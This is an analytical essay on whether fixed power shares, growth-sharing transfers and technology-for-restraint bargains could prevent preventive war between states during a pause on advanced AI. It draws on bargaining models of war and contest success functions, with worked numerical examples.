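# Fixed power shares and growth-sharing rules as solutions to commitment problems

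## What problem would fixed power shares solve?

Fixed power shares are a proposed term of peace between rival states. A state's power share is its part of the combined capabilities that decide who would win a war, and a fixed-share rule keeps each party's share at an agreed level. A growth-sharing rule has the same aim, but has parties that grow faster transfer income or capacity to those that grow more slowly. Both address the risk that a state will attack a rival it expects to be overtaken by. The state may attack while it is still ahead to avoid bargaining later from a weaker position, because the rival cannot credibly promise restraint once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a preventive war and trace it to a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to war, but the deal fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

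The worry is more pressing now because some people want states to pause once AI becomes very advanced. A pause is an agreed period in which states limit AI development or expansion while humanity decides what to do next. The most ambitious version is the long reflection, a long period of deliberation before any irreversible choice about humanity's future, such as settling space. *Long reflection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, lists some suggested lengths. The philosopher Toby Ord proposes centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, and William MacAskill perhaps a million. It also reports an objection from Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson that making the world safe enough for this reflection would itself require large irreversible decisions, including on global governance. A rule that fixed every state's share of world power for centuries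 would be one such decision.

No government has agreed to anything like this. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic argued that humanity should be able to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced systems, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Before the American and Chinese presidents met that September, experts thought they were unlikely to agree to a slowdown (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). The two leaders did agree on a channel for talking about AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

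### Why rivals might grow at different speeds

Economies could keep growing during a pause on AI development. In the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the subject of the podcast episode *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy still roughly doubles every year under a verified slowdown. But some countries could grow faster than others.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains why a lead might widen. Two economies that grow at the same steady percentage rate keep the same relative size. But if machines can do all the work, a country can spend its output on making more labour, which makes more output, and its growth rate rises. In Forethought's simplest model, output follows Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large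 grows twice as fast. A two-to-one lead becomes three-to-one by the time the larger economy has doubled.

That model leaves out trade and copying, which both make it harder for one country to outgrow the rest. Countries that trade grow as a bloc, so a country with less than half of world output could not outgrow all the others if those others traded among themselves. Laggards can also copy what the leader had to discover. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

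*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a simulation study for the American research institute RAND, reaches a similarly divided answer. It models two economies with gaps in technology, deployment and hardware under thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some of them, imitation and slow capital adjustment close the gap; in others, a modest early lead compounds into extreme dominance. In some runs, dominance emerges even without AI systems that improve themselves, because deployment generates data that improve the technology and profits pay for more infrastructure. A pause that halted frontier research but let firms deploy existing systems would stop neither process. Sytsma assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human labour, so the results show what could happen but not how likely it is. This limitation hardly matters for the argument about war, which requires only that a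 state expect to fall behind.

### The bargaining model of war

It is not obvious why falling behind should lead to war. Two states that agree on who would probably win could avoid the destruction of a war by dividing the stakes in line with the odds. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the standard treatment of this puzzle, the political scientist James Fearon asks what could stop two rational governments from finding such a bargain.

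Suppose states A and B dispute a prize of size 1, which might be territory or any bundle of issues. A wins a war with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting reduces A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B, so war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Any peaceful division that gives A more than p − c_A and less than p + c_B leaves both better off than fighting.

Suppose p = 0.6 and fighting costs each side 0.1. The stronger side expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war and will refuse any smaller share. The weaker side expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it will give up as much as 0.7 rather than fight. Any division that gives the stronger side between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both. The width of that range is the sum of the two costs, so a deal is possible because war is wasteful. These costs are measured relative to the stakes, so a state that has little to gain from victory has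 a high cost of fighting even if it expects few losses.

The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that the states are not risk-seeking, and that the prize is divisible. Fearon thinks indivisibility is rarely an obstacle, because governments can add side payments or link one issue to another.

Rational states can still fail to reach the bargain for two main reasons. The first is that each may have private information about its strength or resolve, and a reason to bluff about it. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, points out that AI makes this worse, because states can use satellites to estimate the size of a data centre but not to see which algorithms run inside it. The second is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other. Fixed power shares address the commitment problem but do not directly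 address bluffing.

### A rival on the way up

The commitment problem appears once the odds of victory change over time. In a simple example, a prize is available today and again tomorrow, and a war today would settle who gets it both times. The declining state values tomorrow's prize at 0.9 of today's, so the two together are worth 1.9 to it. Fighting would lower its payoff by 0.1. Its rival would win a war today with probability 0.3 and a war tomorrow with probability 0.7.

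If the declining state attacks today, it wins with probability 0.7 and keeps both prizes:

0.7 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.23

To see what peace offers, start from tomorrow. By then a war would be worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the declining state. Its rival can therefore demand 0.8 of the prize and count on getting it. Knowing this, the rival may try to be generous today, but it cannot hand over more than the whole of today's prize. The best peace on offer is:

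1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.18

Since 1.23 exceeds 1.18, the declining state attacks.

The war leaves both states worse off than a peaceful split would. Suppose the rival discounts the future in the same way and also loses 0.1 by fighting. If the two states split both prizes 70 to 30 in favour of the declining one, it would receive 1.33 and its rival 0.57, against 1.23 and 0.47 from war. Promising the declining state much less tomorrow would also keep the peace if it received the whole prize today. With 0.26 tomorrow, its total would be worth 1.234, slightly more than war. But when tomorrow arrives, the rival has no reason to give 0.26 to a state that will settle for 0.2, and both governments can foresee this.

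In this example the rival never attacks, because the weaker state later gives in peacefully. Fearon's central point is that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears a later attack. A non-aggression pact would therefore not solve the problem. Neither would better knowledge of the rival's character, since the two states already understand each other perfectly. The problem is that the situation will give one side a reason to renege, whoever governs that side.

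Fearon's main illustration is 1914. German leaders watched Russian military power grow and feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans, where Austria-Hungary's stability was at stake. Russia might have wished to promise moderation in exchange for being left alone. But the promise would not have been credible, because a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans and Austria-Hungary would have to put up with it. Fearon argues that this logic made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but does not claim that it caused the First World War by itself.

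The small gap between 1.23 and 1.18 depends on Fearon's assumption that the rising state sets the terms tomorrow. If the declining state set them, it could demand 0.4, because its rival would get only 0.6 from a war. Peace would then be worth 1.36 to the declining state, and it would not attack.

This reassurance fails when the pause is long. Suppose the prize is available in every period forever and is worth 10 in total, with the other numbers unchanged. Attacking today gives the declining state 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 = 6.9. Peace gives it at most 3.61 if the rising state sets the later terms and 3.79 if the declining state does, so it does better by attacking in either case. A state that lets itself be overtaken at the start of a pause lasting centuries accepts worse terms for nearly all of that time.

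### Large, rapid shifts

Fearon treated preventive war as one of three separate commitment problems. Another is pre-emptive war, in which whoever strikes first gains a military advantage. The third arises when states bargain over a source of power, such as a strategic height, so that conceding it weakens a state in the next round of talks. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell argues that bargaining breaks down in all three cases because of a large, rapid shift in the distribution of power. Declining to strike first shifts power to the adversary, and so does giving up the height.

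Under Powell's condition, no promise the rising side can credibly make is enough if what it could secure by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is everything there is to divide minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. For very patient states, if fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize and the rising state's chance of winning goes up by Δ, the declining state fights when Δ(1 − d) > d. With a rise of 0.4, as in the example, the declining state fights unless war would destroy at least 29 per cent of the prize.

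The speed of a power shift matters as much as its size. Take the recurring prize again, but let the rival's chance of winning climb from 0.3 to 0.7 in twenty equal steps of 0.02. Waiting one period now lowers the declining state's value of attacking only from 6.9 to 6.7. The rival can offer up to the whole prize for that period, which makes peace worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 6.7 = 7.03. Because this exceeds 6.9, the rival can buy the declining state off, and it can do so again at every later step. The declining state ends up just as weak as before, but attacking is never its better choice. The sudden shift was dangerous because the rival could not pay enough compensation in the time available. In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell adds that anything that raises the amount a rising state can commit to paying, such as borrowing or outside aid,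 eases the problem.

People disagree about whether AI would produce shifts of this size. Delaney thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would have a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. No treaty could bind such a country afterwards. A reader who had looked into the same question replied that the chance was under 10 per cent, mainly because an attacker would have to reliably disable a rival's nuclear forces. Powell has more general doubts, because the condition seems to require very large shifts and a state can partly offset an economic setback by spending more of its income on arms.

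Fearon has since taken the sceptical side on AI, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer, because it could never test a disarming strike in advance and the defender could respond with decoys or other means of delivery. Powell's formula supports this view. Since Δ cannot exceed 1, no shift in the odds can make a war worthwhile if it would destroy more than half of what is at stake.

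Two other chapters in that collection limit the reassurance. Karl Mueller observes that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's technology, so a government that wrongly expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has the same motive to attack as one that is right. Miles Brundage warns that a state which believes its deterrent is about to fail may feel compelled to strike first. Mueller also notes that an attack on an AI project could be sabotage, a cyberattack or an assassination, any of which might stay covert. Such attacks could be far less destructive than an open war. The motive for preventive attack among nuclear powers therefore looks weakest for invasion and strongest for limited or deniable operations.

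### What the remedies act on

Fearon's article contains an early version of the solution. If states can reliably transfer the sources of military power, a rising state may benefit from giving away some of its new strength, since this can prevent an attack on it. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain too, as an example of this. Thomas Chadefaux later formalized the idea and found that it results in peace.

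Proposals for a pause apply the idea of fixed power shares in three forms. Under growth sharing, faster-growing parties transfer income or productive capacity to slower ones so that the gap between them does not widen. Under joint ownership, rivals hold agreed stakes in the new chip factories, data centres, robots and energy plants that generate future output and power. Caps limit each party's compute (the hardware used to train and run AI systems) or other key resources.

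These rules act on different things, so it helps to distinguish wealth, capability and power. Wealth is what a country produces and earns. Capability is what it can do with its weapons, its AI systems and the industry behind them. Power, in the bargaining model, is the probability p, which depends on the other side's capabilities as much as on one's own. Two states can both grow richer without changing p, and a state can grow richer every year even as p moves against it. RAND (2026) similarly distinguishes the race to develop AI from the races to benefit from it militarily and to adopt it across the economy.

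A state's decision to attack depends only on p and the costs of fighting, and each of the remedies affects p indirectly. Sharing growth as money changes wealth, which stabilizes the balance of power only if the recipient turns the money into capability before the gap opens. Joint ownership covers the sources of future capability, but the country where a jointly owned factory is located can still seize it by force. A cap on compute limits only one ingredient of capability, so a state can still pull ahead in others, for instance by writing better algorithms for the same chips.

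## Does holding relative power constant remove the reason to attack?

In the simplest model, holding relative power constant does remove the reason to attack. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state would not prevent an attack by giving up some of its future strength. Most formal models of war rule this out by assuming that states bargain over territory and cannot alter how their power changes. Real governments also bargain over warships, troop positions and weapons programmes. When Chadefaux lets the states in the model bargain over power too, they never fight, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been.

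### How large a shift causes war

Chadefaux begins with states that cannot bargain over power. Let p(1) be the rising state's chance of winning a war today and p(2) its chance tomorrow. The declining state would lose c by fighting, and it values tomorrow's prize at δ times today's. War is unavoidable if

p(2) > [(1 + δ)/δ] × p(1) + [(1 − δ)/δ] × c

In the earlier two-period example, p(1) was 0.3, δ was 0.9 and c was 0.1, so the right-hand side is about 0.64. The rival's rise to 0.7 exceeded this. If the rival had been due to stop at 0.6, the declining state would have accepted a deal. A rule can therefore keep the peace here while letting the rival's chance more than double from 0.3, as long as it stays below about 0.64.

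How much the rival can safely grow depends mostly on the initial balance of power. If the rival begins with a 0.1 chance of winning, the threshold falls to 0.22, because a dominant state gives up more by waiting. If the rival begins at 0.47 or above, the threshold exceeds 1 and no rise can provoke an attack. Tripling the cost of war moves the threshold only from 0.64 to 0.67, because a state that postpones a costly war must later bargain under the threat of an equally costly one.

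### Why giving up capability binds

Chadefaux then adds a stock of military resources to the model, and each offer divides both the territory and these resources. A state's chance of winning a war in the next period depends on the share of resources it holds after the current deal. With this change, every equilibrium is peaceful.

In the proof, the rising state makes a fixed-share offer, proposing to split the territory according to each side's current chance of winning and to leave the shares of resources unchanged. In the running example, the declining state gets 0.7 of the prize today. Its chance of winning is still 0.7 tomorrow, so its rival must then offer it at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The deal is worth 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.24 to the declining state, slightly more than the 1.23 it could expect from attacking. The rising state gets 0.66, against 0.47 from war. Because the rising state can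 always make this offer, it would never do better by making one that leads to war.

Suppose the rival scraps enough weapons today to hold its chance of winning at 0.64. The declining state could then get 0.36 − 0.1 = 0.26 by fighting tomorrow, so the rival will offer 0.26 out of self-interest. A promise of 0.26 without disarmament would not have worked, because the rival would have had no reason to keep it once its chance of winning reached 0.7.

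The concession binds only for as long as the rival would need to rebuild. Naval limits can bind for years, because ships take years to build and crews take years to train. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept the French fleet at two-thirds the size of the British one to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Troop withdrawals are much easier to undo. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered a ten-kilometre pullback along the German border, and General Joffre later reversed it.

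Chadefaux gives many such examples, including the partition of Poland and the European Coal and Steel Community. They show that states do bargain over power, but not how often such bargains prevent war. Chadefaux suspects that there are many more cases, because states quietly refrain from growing in ways that would alarm their neighbours. This is plausible but hard to check, because such restraint leaves little evidence.

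Freezing power shares is only one of the deals that would work. The declining state accepts any deal worth at least 1.23, so the rival can grow stronger if it gives up enough of today's prize. If the rival's chance of winning stays at 0.3, it must leave the declining state 0.69 of the prize. If it wants to reach 0.5, it must leave 0.87, and to reach 0.64 it must leave the whole prize. Each increase of 0.1 in its chance of winning requires it to give up another 0.09 of the prize. A strict fixed-share rule would forbid the deals that let the rival grow stronger, even though they keep the peace equally well.

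The model makes two generous assumptions. It assumes that each state can see everything the other holds, which leaves out the hidden investment that the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro study. It also assumes that the agreement covers all military resources, so no state can grow in ways the deal does not control.

### Small drifts that add up

The threshold of 0.64 comes from a game with only two rounds. During a long pause, states would bargain many times, and a rule that tolerated a small deviation in every round might allow a large one over time. The political scientist Colin Krainin finds in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) that slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause war.

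In the earlier example, a rival rose in twenty small steps without provoking an attack, but the states valued each period only 0.9 times as much as the one before. If they were more patient, the same rise could provoke an attack.

Suppose the two states value each period at 0.99 of the one before, so that a prize available forever is worth 100. The declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning and would get 0.7 × 100 − 0.1 = 69.9 by attacking now. Suppose also that it sets the terms in every round, the arrangement most favourable to peace. If the rival's chance rises once, from 0.300 to 0.304, peace is worth 70.0 to the declining state and it does not attack.

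A rise this small would not cause an attack by itself, but it does if it recurs in every round. After ten rounds, the rival's chance of winning is 0.34, and it could get 33.9 by fighting then. That is worth 30.7 when discounted to the present, and the rival will not settle for less because it can wait. This leaves at most 69.3 for the declining state, which therefore attacks at the start.

A fixed-share rule that allows for measurement error must therefore limit how far power shares can move from the agreed levels overall, as well as how much they can change between inspections. The first limit would have to be tight for the governments most likely to want a pause lasting centuries, because they care most about the distant future.

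### Where bargaining over power fails

Chadefaux devotes much of the article to when the peaceful result breaks down. For example, states cannot hand over some capabilities, such as morale, training, experience and knowledge. Chadefaux thinks this problem is less serious than it looks, because these capabilities mainly multiply the value of material forces. If power equals M^a × I^(1−a), where M is material capabilities and I is immaterial ones, a state can offset any gain in I by cutting M.

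However, the necessary cut could be very large. If a is 0.5, a state whose immaterial capabilities double must give up half its material ones. If a is 0.25, it must give up seven-eighths. The parties would also have to agree on how much the immaterial side had grown, which would be especially hard for better algorithms because they are a kind of knowledge.

Other capabilities cannot be divided into small amounts. A state's first nuclear weapon abruptly increases its power, and the state cannot give up half of that increase. It may then have to choose between a concession too small to reassure its rival and one so large that the state itself, rather than its rival, has reason to fear the future.

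A more general problem is that wealth is also a source of power. In Chadefaux's peaceful model, weapons affect only the odds of victory and territory affects only welfare. Power plants and chip factories affect both, so a state that gives them up to keep the peace also makes its citizens poorer. Chadefaux doubts, for instance, that China would slow its economic growth merely to reassure its neighbours.

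Chadefaux considers the extreme case in which the same holdings supply all of a state's benefits and all of its power. Fearon analysed this case in 1996 and found that states would still avoid war. Chadefaux shows that this finding depends on both states valuing the future equally.

Suppose two states have even odds today and would each lose 0.1 by fighting. One is declining and will be defenceless tomorrow unless it holds at least 0.7 of the territory today. It values tomorrow 0.9 times as much as today, so war is worth 0.85 to it, while a deal that gives it less than 0.7 is worth at most 0.79. Its rival values tomorrow only 0.1 times as much as today, so war is worth 0.45 to it, while a deal that concedes at least 0.7 is worth at most 0.39. No division gives both states as much as war would, so they fight.

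Chadefaux speculates that autocracies are more patient than democracies, which would make a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy the most dangerous pair. But nobody can observe a government's patience directly, and Chadefaux warns against reading much into the speculation.

Third parties create another obstacle. Suppose state B lies between A and C, and C is in decline. B can reassure C by giving up some of its strength, but this also weakens B against A. Suppose A would have a 0.7 chance of beating B if B made the concession, 0.3 if B fought C and won, and 0.9 if B fought C and lost. If B has a 0.8 chance of beating C, A's average chance after such a war is 0.42. The concession therefore leaves A's chance 0.28 higher than war would, a loss to B with a present value of about 0.25. B will fight C if the two states' combined losses from fighting would be smaller than that.

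This model excludes alliances and any contact between A and C, and Chadefaux does not claim that it describes three-way rivalry in general. It may still help explain why a deal between only two great powers could fail. If A also accepted a fixed share, B could reassure C without losing ground to A. For such a deal to work, every state with significant power would have to take part.

Leaders may also be unable to carry out the agreements they sign. In 1930 the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, accepted new limits on the navy in the London Naval Agreement. Many right-wing politicians and much of the army saw this as treason, and an assassin tried to kill him the same year. Even a leader who survives cannot bind a successor who values weapons for their own sake, and every signatory would change government many times over a pause lasting centuries.

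### When equal growth changes the odds

All of this assumes that fixed shares of resources produce fixed odds of victory. Whether they do depends on what economists call a contest success function, the formula that turns two sides' resources into a chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two forms of it. If the sides hold C₁ and C₂, the first side's chance in the ratio form is

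p₁ = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

and in the logistic difference form it is

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C₁ − C₂)))

The parameters m and k measure how decisive an advantage is. With m = 1 and k = 0.5, the two forms give the larger side these chances of winning:

| Holdings | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 12 and 8 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 24 and 16 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 12 and 10 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

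The larger side holds 60 per cent of the total in each of the first three rows. Its chance of winning stays the same in the ratio form, but in the difference form it becomes almost certain to win after the total doubles twice. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, explains that the ratio form is unchanged when both sides multiply their efforts by the same number, whereas the logistic difference form is unchanged when both add the same amount. If the difference form is right, the states should therefore keep the gap between them constant, as in the last row, and let the larger state's share fall.

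The mistake could be enough to cause a war. If holdings of 6 and 4 double before the next round of bargaining, the smaller state's chance of winning falls from 0.27 to 0.12 under the difference form. With the recurring prize worth 10 and each period valued at 0.9 of the last, that state would get about 2.6 by attacking at once and at most 2.2 from peace. It therefore has a motive for preventive war even though its rival has obeyed the fixed-share rule.

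Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to apply in close to ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. The difference form suits wars in which the weaker side has places to hide, information is poor, and the victor tires or gets distracted. A side with no forces loses everything in the ratio form but keeps some chance of success in the difference form.

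Whether disarmament can last also depends on the form. In the ratio form, if neither side has any weapons, the first to acquire even one raises its chance of winning from one half to certainty, so both will arm. In the difference form, a small force gives only a small advantage, so both sides may prefer to stay disarmed. Equal shares at a very low level of armament would therefore be much harder to sustain if the ratio form is correct.

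The best available evidence comes from 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, built a formula that has both forms as limiting cases and fitted it to these battles. A parameter in the formula equals 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. Hwang estimated it at 1.13 (standard error 0.22), so the data clearly favour something close to the ratio form.

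Suppose two sides start with 6 and 4 units. Under the ratio form, the larger side can add 1.5 units for every unit the smaller side adds without changing the odds. Under the difference form, it can add only one. Hwang's estimate implies about 1.6, with a 95 per cent range from 1.3 to 1.9, so these battles are consistent with a fixed-share rule but not with a fixed gap.

This evidence gives fixed shares some support, but it comes from single battles between armies of foot soldiers, cavalry and cannon. The outcome of a war between nuclear powers might depend on whether a few weapons survive a first strike, and seventeenth-century battles provide little guidance about that.

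### New weapons and old measurements

Fixed shares can also fail under the ratio form, because m may change as the technology of war changes. Hwang estimates m at 0.70 for the seventeenth-century battles and 3.42 for 188 observations from the Second World War. With these values, a side with 60 per cent of the resources would have won with probability 0.57 in the earlier period and 0.80 in the later one. The comparison is rough, because the older data are counts of soldiers and the later data are estimates of combat power. Still, m could easily rise this much during a long pause, and the smaller state's chance of winning would then fall even if neither side's holdings changed.

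A new weapon can also favour one side. Jia and colleagues describe a version of the ratio form in which each side's resources are multiplied by its effectiveness. If the state with 4 units makes each of them twice as effective, its chance of winning rises from 0.40 to 0.57. In the recurring example, the larger state would get 5.9 by attacking before the improvement takes effect, but can expect less than 5 from peace. A cap on the number of weapons would not remove this motive to attack.

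Under the difference form, a new weapon can change the odds of winning even when both sides acquire it. Doubling k from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance that a state with 6 units defeats one with 4 from 0.73 to 0.88, just as doubling both stockpiles did. Ewerhart's *A typology of military conflict based on the Hirshleifer contest* studies this form in full and finds that advances in weaponry are an important cause of conflict, though they sometimes help to end it.

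States could try to correct for such changes by fixing an overall measure of power instead of a count of weapons or factories, but no measure is reliable enough at present. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that attempts to quantify national power face many methodological difficulties because power has so many dimensions. Researchers have long relied on the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines military, industrial and population data.

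Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the standard capability ratio predicted the outcomes of militarized disputes barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to build a new score from the same data, and its predictions were better by an order of magnitude. Much of the problem therefore lay in how the old ratio combined the data. But a score that predicts past disputes well may fail once a new technology changes what wins wars, and governments might be reluctant to rely on a formula they cannot easily explain for their security.

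Carroll and Kenkel also found that conflict was most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had a preponderance of power. The offer in Chadefaux's proof avoids this mismatch because it both freezes the resources and divides the territory in line with the odds. A rule that froze power but left a strong state with few of the benefits would remove the fear of decline but leave that state with a different reason to fight.

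## How would a growth-sharing rule keep shares constant?

When economies grow at different rates, an agreed division of power lasts only if the parties keep correcting it. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), an essay on the scenario in which the United States and China slow AI development together, gives the example of an American economy growing by 150 per cent a year and a Chinese economy growing by 100 per cent. After ten years, America would be nine times as large and "could easily crush its rival". This figure is correct if the two start out equal, since the ratio between them grows by a factor of 2.5/2, or 1.25, each year, and 1.25¹⁰ is about 9.3. At more familiar rates of 5 and 2 per cent, reaching the same ratio would take 77 years.

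Growth this uneven could provoke an attack in the first year. Suppose each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of combined capacity, as in the ratio form with m = 1. The slower state's chance then falls from 0.50 to 0.44 within a year. Suppose also that the states are dividing the same recurring prize as before and that a war costs each side 0.1. If both states value each year at 0.95 of the one before, the prize is worth 20 in total. The slower state would get 0.5 × 20 − 0.1 = 9.9 by attacking now. If it waits and its rival sets the later terms, peace is worth at most 9.35, so it attacks. If both states valued each year at only 0.9 of the one before, the rival could offer just enough to prevent the attack.

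In Plan A, the parties confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that they all monitor heavily. Monitoring would let each government see how fast the other was growing, but keeping their shares constant would also require a rule for how much the faster-growing state must hand over.

### The size of the transfer

Let K be the two states' combined productive capacity at the start of a year, and let s be the agreed share of the state that turns out to grow faster. This state starts with sK and multiplies it by G₁. The other starts with (1 − s)K and multiplies it by G₂. At the end of the year the faster state holds sG₁K, but it is entitled only to the fraction s of the new total. The difference is what it must transfer:

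sG₁K − s[sG₁ + (1 − s)G₂]K = s(1 − s)(G₁ − G₂)K

If both states start with 100 units, they have 250 and 200 after a year of growth. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 200 = 25 units, and the transfer leaves each state with 225. The faster-growing state gives up 10 per cent of its new total, or a sixth of its growth that year. If the growth rates stay the same, it will owe 10 per cent every year.

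With more than two parties, each state owes its agreed share of K times the difference between its own growth factor and the group's average. States with below-average growth receive payments.

A small state that grows quickly gives up the largest fraction of its capacity. At the same growth rates, a state with 60 per cent of combined capacity would give up 8 per cent of its new total, while one with 10 per cent would give up 18 per cent. After the transfer, every party has grown at the same average rate, so the state with 10 per cent keeps only a tenth of any extra growth it produces and has less reason to invest.

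### Paying in income or in capacity

The formula assumes that the faster-growing state hands over capacity itself, such as data centres, robots or power plants. Money would be easier to send, but sending it would keep power shares constant only under certain conditions.

Suppose each state consumes the same fixed fraction of its output, and the faster-growing one pays the other out of what its own citizens would have consumed. If the recipient's citizens consume the money, living standards in the two countries can stay equal, but productive capacity still diverges ninefold. The payments must also keep growing, from 10 per cent of the payer's consumption budget after one year to 45 per cent after ten, when they fund about 80 per cent of the recipient's consumption.

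The payer therefore becomes more tempted to stop as the recipient loses the power to enforce payment. After ten years the slower state has about a tenth of combined capacity, produces about a tenth of combined output without any help, and, in the ratio form, has about a one-in-ten chance of winning a war. It could not expect to win more by fighting than it already produces, so it could not use the threat of war to make its rival keep paying. The slower state's government can foresee this, so the promise of income does little to remove its motive to attack at the start.

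The gap would grow more slowly if the payer cut its own investment to fund the payments. If the 10 per cent came out of its capacity each year, the payer would be 3.2 times as large as its rival after ten years instead of 9.3 times. The gap would disappear only if the recipient also turned the whole payment into capacity, which it could not do if the payer and its allies refused to sell it advanced chips.

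The table shows what different arrangements would leave each state with after ten years, as a multiple of its starting capacity.

| Arrangement | Faster state | Slower state |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, or payments out of consumption that the recipient consumes | 9,537 | 1,024 |
| Faster state slows to its rival's pace | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Yearly transfers of capacity | 3,325 | 3,325 |
| Slower state learns to grow as fast | 9,537 | 9,537 |

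Transfers of capacity leave both states with over three times the capacity they would have if the faster-growing state slowed down. Combined capacity still ends up 37 per cent lower than with no rule, because the transfers move factories from a country where capacity multiplies by 2.5 to one where it multiplies by 2. Sharing knowledge avoids this loss, since a state that teaches its methods to a rival can still use them itself.

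Transferring capacity also makes the agreement less fragile than transferring income does. If the faster state skips a payment, its share rises from 50 to 56 per cent, but the recipient keeps everything it has already received, so it can respond while it is still nearly an equal.

The drawback is that the recipient can use its new capacity to produce weapons. Suppose the two states have equal capacity, but the recipient spends 20 per cent of it on its armed forces and the payer spends 10 per cent. If each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined forces, the recipient has a two-thirds chance. A payer worried about this would want the agreement to limit military spending as well.

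### Growing in proportion

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) suggests that great powers could agree to "grow proportionally", roughly keeping the balance of power and resources they first agreed on. The deal would act as insurance if they signed it before knowing who would pull ahead. If one side grew too fast or tried to take a larger share, the other would retaliate.

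A growth-sharing rule works only if each side can observe the other's resources and strategic capabilities well enough. Growth must also be balanced so that no single defection is decisive, and both sides must be patient enough to value future cooperation above a quick gain.

Arms control provides some precedent for the first of these conditions. The American and Soviet agreements known as SALT and START relied on satellites and on-site inspections to check nuclear arsenals. But Forethought worries that a state could secretly amass the technologies it needed to break away. In that case, even an agreement that tracked every factory would miss the most important technologies.

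Whether one defection could be decisive depends on the balance between offence and defence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against nuclear weapons so that each superpower remained vulnerable to the other. Forethought suggests that rivals might similarly preserve a way to disable each other's capabilities by sacrificing their own. A state would then need a much larger lead before it gained anything by abandoning the deal. Fast growth alone is less of a problem than a new weapon, because even at Alexander's growth rates, a year without a transfer raises the faster state's share by only six percentage points.

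A patient government is less tempted to cheat, because it would be risking decades of cooperation for one year's gain. But Krainin's work implies that patience also makes small, persistent shifts in power more dangerous.

### Trading discoveries for restraint

A leader could also share some of its technology on condition that its rival gives up trying to develop the most dangerous kind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this bargain as a repeated game between two states, one of which starts a few discoveries ahead. In each period, either state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery. Any new discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then benefits in every later period, and the loser is harmed. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states.

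Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently. The leader gains certainty that it will reach transformative AI first. The laggard keeps gaining knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader experiments.

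The deal sometimes works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. A laggard that is close behind would rather try to win, and a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share. In one numerical example, both states cooperate when the gap is two discoveries. The laggard defects if the gap is one, and the leader defects if it is three or more.

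The Goldilocks effect arises when ordinary discoveries come quickly and are moderately valuable, when each is unlikely to produce transformative AI, and when much depends on who develops it first. High stakes help because they make the leader more willing to share to avoid a race. In the numerical example, the leader refuses to share at any gap when the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1. A large enough gap prevents a race if ordinary discoveries are worth little, in some cases because the laggard gives up without being offered anything, but no gap allows a deal if they are worth too much.

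Stafford and Trager also let the leader pay the laggard money. In some cases this fails where sharing technology would have worked. The laggard stands still while the leader advances, so the gap widens and the leader becomes less willing to pay. Eventually the leader could stop paying without causing a race. The laggard expects this and would resume research just before that point, so the leader would stop paying even earlier. By the same reasoning, the deal collapses from the outset. This happens when discoveries are frequent but transformative AI is probably a long way off, which could well describe a long pause. When discoveries are rare, the payments can last long enough to be worth accepting, and in some cases money works where sharing technology does not.

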